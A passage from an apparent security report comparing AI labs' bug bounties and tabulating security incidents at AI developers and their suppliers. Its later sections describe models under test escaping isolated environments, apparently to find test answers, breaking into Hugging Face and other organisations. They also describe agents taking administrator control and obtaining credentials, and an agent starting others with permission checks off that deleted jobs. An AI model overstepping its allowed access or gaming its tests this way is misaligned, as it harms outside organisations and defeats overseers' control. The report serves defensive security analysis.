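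The break-ins do establish that the first step of an attack is cheap. Hacktron's total AI budget was tiny compared with the $1 million that RAND allows for an attack at its third grade, which covers organised criminals. Such a group could afford hundreds of attempts at the outer systems of every frontier lab. A lab should therefore expect somebody to get into its outer systems, and spend accordingly on the boundaries further in.

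### What labs pay for a warning

OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, paying from $200 (Fortune, 2023) to $20,000 per confirmed flaw. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, 2025). By comparison, Google has paid outside researchers since 2010.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Highest advertised reward | $100,000 | $151,515 for its most sensitive online products; $250,000 for its Chrome browser |
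| Typical payment | $590.95 on average over three months, as of spring 2026 | About $10,000 per valid Chrome report in 2024 |
| Separate programme for AI | Safety bounty since March 2026, for abuse and safety risks | AI bounty since October 2025, up to $30,000, with jailbreaks excluded |
| Sites that vendors run | The help forum was excluded | Excluded |

OpenAI's and Google's maximum rewards are fairly close, but their average rewards differ more. OpenAI's average comes from the news site DIGIT, which also counted 417 rewarded flaws. Google's is based on $3.4 million paid for 337 reports. Browser flaws take more specialised skill to find than most website flaws, so part of the gap reflects harder work. Still, OpenAI's payments look small even for serious problems. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a top-priority report that OpenAI closed, then reopened and paid $2,000 for.

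Hacktron received $6,500. If the AI really cost $3,000, the three researchers were left with less than $1,200 each for finding a route into OpenAI's internal code. A year earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made its model answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic has offered the same sum for jailbreaks. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its prize was for a single contest winner and Hacktron's award covered only half of the attack. Still, the amounts suggest that labs have thought harder about the harm a misbehaving model could cause than about the harm from a stolen login.

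Trent rightly complains that such a bounty is far below what a criminal or a spy would pay. No lab could match a state's offer for its weights, but it doesn't have to. A bounty has to attract people who would never sell to criminals, and they also value publicity and avoiding legal trouble. Hacktron, for example, got worldwide press coverage for its story. A reward of a few hundred dollars may still be too small to interest the best of them, who can earn more by looking for flaws in Chrome.

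Higher rewards also bring more reports to check, and AI makes reports easy to write. According to SecurityWeek, Google is restructuring its rewards to focus on complex memory flaws and has temporarily stopped accepting product reports through its open-source programme. A similar volume of reports could easily overwhelm a lab with a small security team.

The rules about vendors matter more than the reward money. OpenAI said that it had explicitly excluded tests of the forum, and that its award was only for the flaw on its own side. Google tells researchers that it can't authorise tests of sites its vendors run. These limits are sound because a company can't give permission to break into someone else's server. OpenAI's programme did have a category for vendors such as Salesforce and Google Workspace in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, but offering a reward for reports of exposed data doesn't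 give researchers permission to attack the vendor.

The exclusion still steers honest researchers away from the kind of place where both 2026 intrusions began, and criminals will ignore it. A lab could close much of this gap by contracting with vendors that allow joint tests and run their own bounties. Discourse, which had a bounty, received Hacktron's report on a Saturday, had a fix ready by that Monday, and isolated its image processing so that the next such flaw would do less harm.

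## Incidents at AI developers and their suppliers

Hacktron's researchers stopped as soon as they had proved their point, but a real incident continues until somebody notices it. Real incidents therefore also show how long a company takes to notice and what it tells others. The table lists the main documented incidents at AI developers and their suppliers, with one at Microsoft for comparison. Detection time runs from the start of the incident, and containment time from its detection.

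| Incident | What was reached | Route | Time to detect | Time to contain | Practice that failed | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from May 2022 | Confidential files on AI chips and data centres | An engineer copied them to a personal account | About 19 months | Weeks | Insider monitoring | US prosecutors |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Employees' discussions of AI designs | A hacker entered the internal messaging system | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The press, in July 2024 |
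| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Model weights | Somebody reposted them | Days | Never | Control of recipients | The person who posted them |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Email at 22 organisations | Logins forged with a stolen signing key | A month | Under three weeks | Replacing old keys | Microsoft |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | Compressed model weights | A customer's employee posted them | Days | Never | Control of recipients | The poster; Mistral confirmed it |
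| Mixpanel, a supplier to OpenAI, November 2025 | Names and email addresses of OpenAI's API users | An intruder entered Mixpanel's systems | Unclear | Unclear | Supplier control | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026 | No known intrusion; 133 million exchanges ran without biological filters | A setting meant for internal use | 11 months | Unclear | Keeping controls independent | Anthropic |
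| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | Outside organisations' systems | Models under test had unintended internet access | Up to seven months | Testing stopped the same day | Checking isolation; vendor oversight | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's vendors, April 2026 | Mythos Preview and other models | Contractors obtained a key | Several weeks | 90 minutes | Supplier control; least privilege | Anthropic; probably the press first |
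| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hugging Face's production systems; OpenAI's research cluster | Models under test escaped through a software flaw | 11 days | One day | Isolation; response to early alerts | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta and Google, 2026 | Outside companies' systems | Models under test | Unclear | Unclear | Isolation | Both companies confirmed it |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An executive conference room | A hidden recording device | Two days | Arrest after nine days | Control of access to rooms | US prosecutors |

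### Leaked weights and stolen ideas

Two of these incidents made model weights public, and neither involved a break-in. Meta announced LLaMA for approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and a download link was circulating a week later. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The copy carried a watermark, which can help identify a leaker but can't reverse the leak.

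Both developers had deliberately given the weights to outsiders, so the security of the weights then depended on the least careful recipient. This is a good reason to treat models that run on customers' machines as a separate environment, as RAND does.

No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights has become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found none up to December 2025, and none of the 2026 disclosures described here reports one.

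In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker didn't get into the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that no customer data was involved and that the hacker seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The case shows that a lab could keep a successful intrusion from the public for over a year, though it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI guarded its weights.

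### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors were using models outside their assigned work. They had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which identifies a program when it sends requests to a model. According to rud.is, the flaw was in a data collection platform. The Next Web reported that the contractors had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about them and closed the access route the same day. The contractors had not reached model weights, customer data or the company's core networks.

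Ninety minutes is an excellent response time, but Mythos Preview had been exposed for more than 200 times as long. thezvi considers distillation, which means training another model on Mythos Preview's answers, the most worrying possible use. According to rud.is, Anthropic defines a distillation attack as successful once it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts. A script that sent one question every two minutes would collect that many in 14 days. There is no public evidence that the contractors tried this.

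The key taken from the labelling platform should have worked only for the models that the platform's workers were assigned to, but it also worked for others. If the key had been limited to those models, the flaw would have given the contractors little that they didn't already have.

#### Was this the group in the press reports?

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Mythos without permission. Tech Brew (2026) dates their first access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it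 was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

This is very probably the same event. Both accounts involve contractors and a vendor's systems in April 2026, and the period from 7 to 21 April matches the "roughly two weeks" in Anthropic's August risk report. The live demonstration suggests that the access still worked shortly before the story appeared, so a reporter's questions may have been the outside tip. The accounts differ slightly, since one describes several contractors and the other describes a chat group that included at least one. None of them explicitly makes the connection, so the match is an inference.

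### A setting that switched off its own alarm

A much larger problem on the same platforms was that the biological filters blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026. Vendors' workers use these platforms to talk to Anthropic's models and grade the answers, and about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges during that period. Only the vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

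A flag intended for internal use caused the gap. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have blocked. A lab normally relies on detection to reveal that prevention has failed, but this setting disabled both. An intruder who turns off the logs before copying a file creates the same situation on purpose, though this gap had nothing to do with stolen weights.

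Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it had kept the transcripts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had every message people sent during the period checked by Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

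Those numbers could also be the basis for a simple alarm that goes off when flags stop appearing. If the original filters would have flagged a similar number, Anthropic should have seen three or four flags a day on average. Deliberate testing comes in bursts, so one day without flags would have meant little, but several weeks without any should have looked odd. Software can detect a gap like that without analyzing any biological content.

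Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. It has since corrected its rating for that period and says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

Anthropic has disclosed at least one other gap in its monitoring. An employee set an agent to work on a broadly worded task in a highly sensitive computing cluster, although the company neither logged nor automatically monitored this person's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, the incident was discovered because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. If the agent had copied files instead, the incident might have gone unnoticed.

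### Models under test that entered other companies' systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that a model under test had entered an outside organisation's systems. In the cases OpenAI and Anthropic have described, the models were doing hacking exercises with their usual cyber safeguards reduced or switched off. This is a normal way to measure what a model can do, but it makes isolating the test environment much more important.

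#### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. The technical report that OpenAI published later makes it possible to follow the response almost day by day:

- On 26 May, or around then, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to.
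- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to the cyber tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them.
- On 5 July, after an internal package store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. The next day, agents reached the internet again through another unknown flaw in the same software.
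- From 11 to 13 July agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 19 July OpenAI received another alert. By the next day it had connected its own models to the intrusion and begun to contain them.

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape, but 23 days passed between the June alert and containment. The monitoring worked in June, but OpenAI made the wrong decision about how to respond to the alert, and information about the agents' earlier behaviour didn't reach the leaders who could have connected the events. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

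Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity by itself. By then the agents had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used exposed passwords or keys for a few accounts at other services.

The isolation failed even though OpenAI had followed some of the usual advice. Its network controls blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet, and the test machines got their software from an internal package store. But the store itself could reach the internet, and many workloads shared one credential for it. An internal store protects a lab from malicious packages only if the lab also treats the store as a trust boundary. One of the underlying machines also had an unpatched, publicly known flaw in its operating system.

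Agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its cloud secrets. OpenAI says the incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and didn't affect customer data. An outsider who had taken over one of these agents would have started with the same access as the agent.

By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that, as part of the clean-up, it had shut down every workload using the affected family of models and locked away the weights. Six days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which was still receiving a little traffic. With a complete register of checkpoints, OpenAI would presumably have found it sooner, and it would need the same register after a theft.

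Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another escape at OpenAI that summer, disclosed a day earlier. The company paused a pre-release model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

#### Anthropic and its testing vendor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left internet access open, so Anthropic's models could get online without breaking out of the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, and neither company checked whether this was true.

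OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday. Neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data.

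In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

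For security engineers, the operational failure is the simpler one to fix. A routine check for internet access before each run would have found the open connection. A network monitor could also have helped, since the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer reading a small random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Even the right transcript would have shown a model attacking a computer, as the exercise required.

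#### One vendor, several labs

Vendor oversight was also a problem outside Anthropic. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three companies involved one supplier. The OpenAI incident is presumably separate from the Hugging Face tests, because those ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta's case involved one outside company, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three. Much less is known about how Meta and Google detected and contained the activity.

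Few companies can build realistic hacking exercises, so it makes sense for labs to share a specialist vendor. But the vendor's mistakes can then affect several labs at once, and a lab that finds one may be the only source of warning for the others. OpenAI's disclosure did more to uncover Anthropic's incidents than anything in Anthropic's contract with its vendor. A routine duty to notify the vendor's other customers would be more reliable than waiting for a lab to publish what it found.

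The Mixpanel breach shows the same dependence, with a longer delay. Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website, became aware of an intruder on 9 November 2025 but didn't give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI told its customers the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. A 16-day delay is less serious for email addresses than it would be for model weights, because in that time a thief with a connection of ten megabits a second could copy most of a two-terabyte model.

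### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. The device's contents were encrypted. On 9 October police arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the Justice Department's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

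Prosecutors say security cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, he allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the building that contained his wallet, identity card and a similar device. Officials think the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

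The OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, or trying to. The charge doesn't require proof that he worked for anyone else. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

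Two days is the shortest detection time in the table. It's unclear whether OpenAI found the device in a planned sweep, which RAND recommends from SL3, or by luck. If the allegations are true, the lock on the room was the weaker control, because an employee without permission could still get in five days after the discovery. (Investigators may have left it that way to see who came back.)

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google didn't become suspicious until December 2023, by which time he had taken more than a thousand files and was involved with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Google had far more security experience than any young lab, yet an employee with ordinary access went unnoticed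 for about 19 months. The case supports the experts who worry most about insiders and is evidence against threat models that leave them out.

### Microsoft's stolen key

The labs' record could look worse than it is unless it is compared with incidents at established companies such as Microsoft. In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading the email of 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud service, including the US State and Commerce departments. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge proof that they were legitimate users. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and business accounts too.

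The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June and told Microsoft. The department had paid extra for detailed logs, which many other customers lacked, and had written its own alert. Microsoft then took less than three weeks to block the key.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and had no alert for old keys still in use. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for months after it knew the explanation was unsupported. It still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

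Microsoft had by then run its Security Development Lifecycle for almost twenty years. Its failures closely resemble those at the labs. A credential gave too much access, an exception stayed in place after the reason for it had gone, and an outsider noticed the problem first. These cases therefore don't establish that labs are less secure than mature companies. Microsoft also had most of the practices a lab might copy from a mature company and still overlooked a key, so a lab shouldn't expect those practices alone to make it safe.

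The labs have recently disclosed incidents faster than Microsoft did in 2023. Microsoft told the public about its breach that July, nearly four weeks after the State Department's warning. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after discovering it, and Anthropic published its first three test incidents six days after finding them. An independent, government-backed board investigated Microsoft, while the labs' incident reports come mainly from the labs themselves, though OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR to examine how their models behaved.

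### The incidents that nobody counts

The table includes only incidents that someone detected and disclosed. In an invented example, two labs each have 12 incidents in a year. The careful lab detects nine and publishes six, while the careless lab detects three and publishes one. The careful lab then looks worse, with six times as many incidents on the public record.

AI developers sometimes miss incidents, and the public may learn the details of known ones late or not at all. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four test incidents it eventually found. OpenAI knew about the messaging breach for more than a year before the public did. According to The Next Web, Anthropic completely redacted one incident in its August report, although a Claude model it had asked to review the draft identified that incident as among the most informative about its models' alignment.

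Outsiders have trouble checking how complete a disclosure is. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully said which period, models and tests its 141,006 runs covered, or whether the first three incidents were the only ones. The last question was warranted, because there was a fourth incident.

Seven of the table's 12 rows concern OpenAI or Anthropic. This may be because both are large targets or because they publish more than most of their rivals, and the count is consistent with either explanation. The public learned of the exposed xAI key and the open DeepSeek database because outsiders found them, so a short list of known incidents at those two companies is weak evidence of good security.

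The bias also affects which kinds of incidents become known. A company can fairly comfortably announce that contractors misused a key but took no weights. It would have much stronger reasons to delay or limit an announcement that a foreign state had copied its best model, and California's reporting rule probably wouldn't require an announcement. The absence of a confirmed theft could therefore mean that nobody has stolen a closed frontier model, or that a capable intelligence service has stolen one without the lab noticing.
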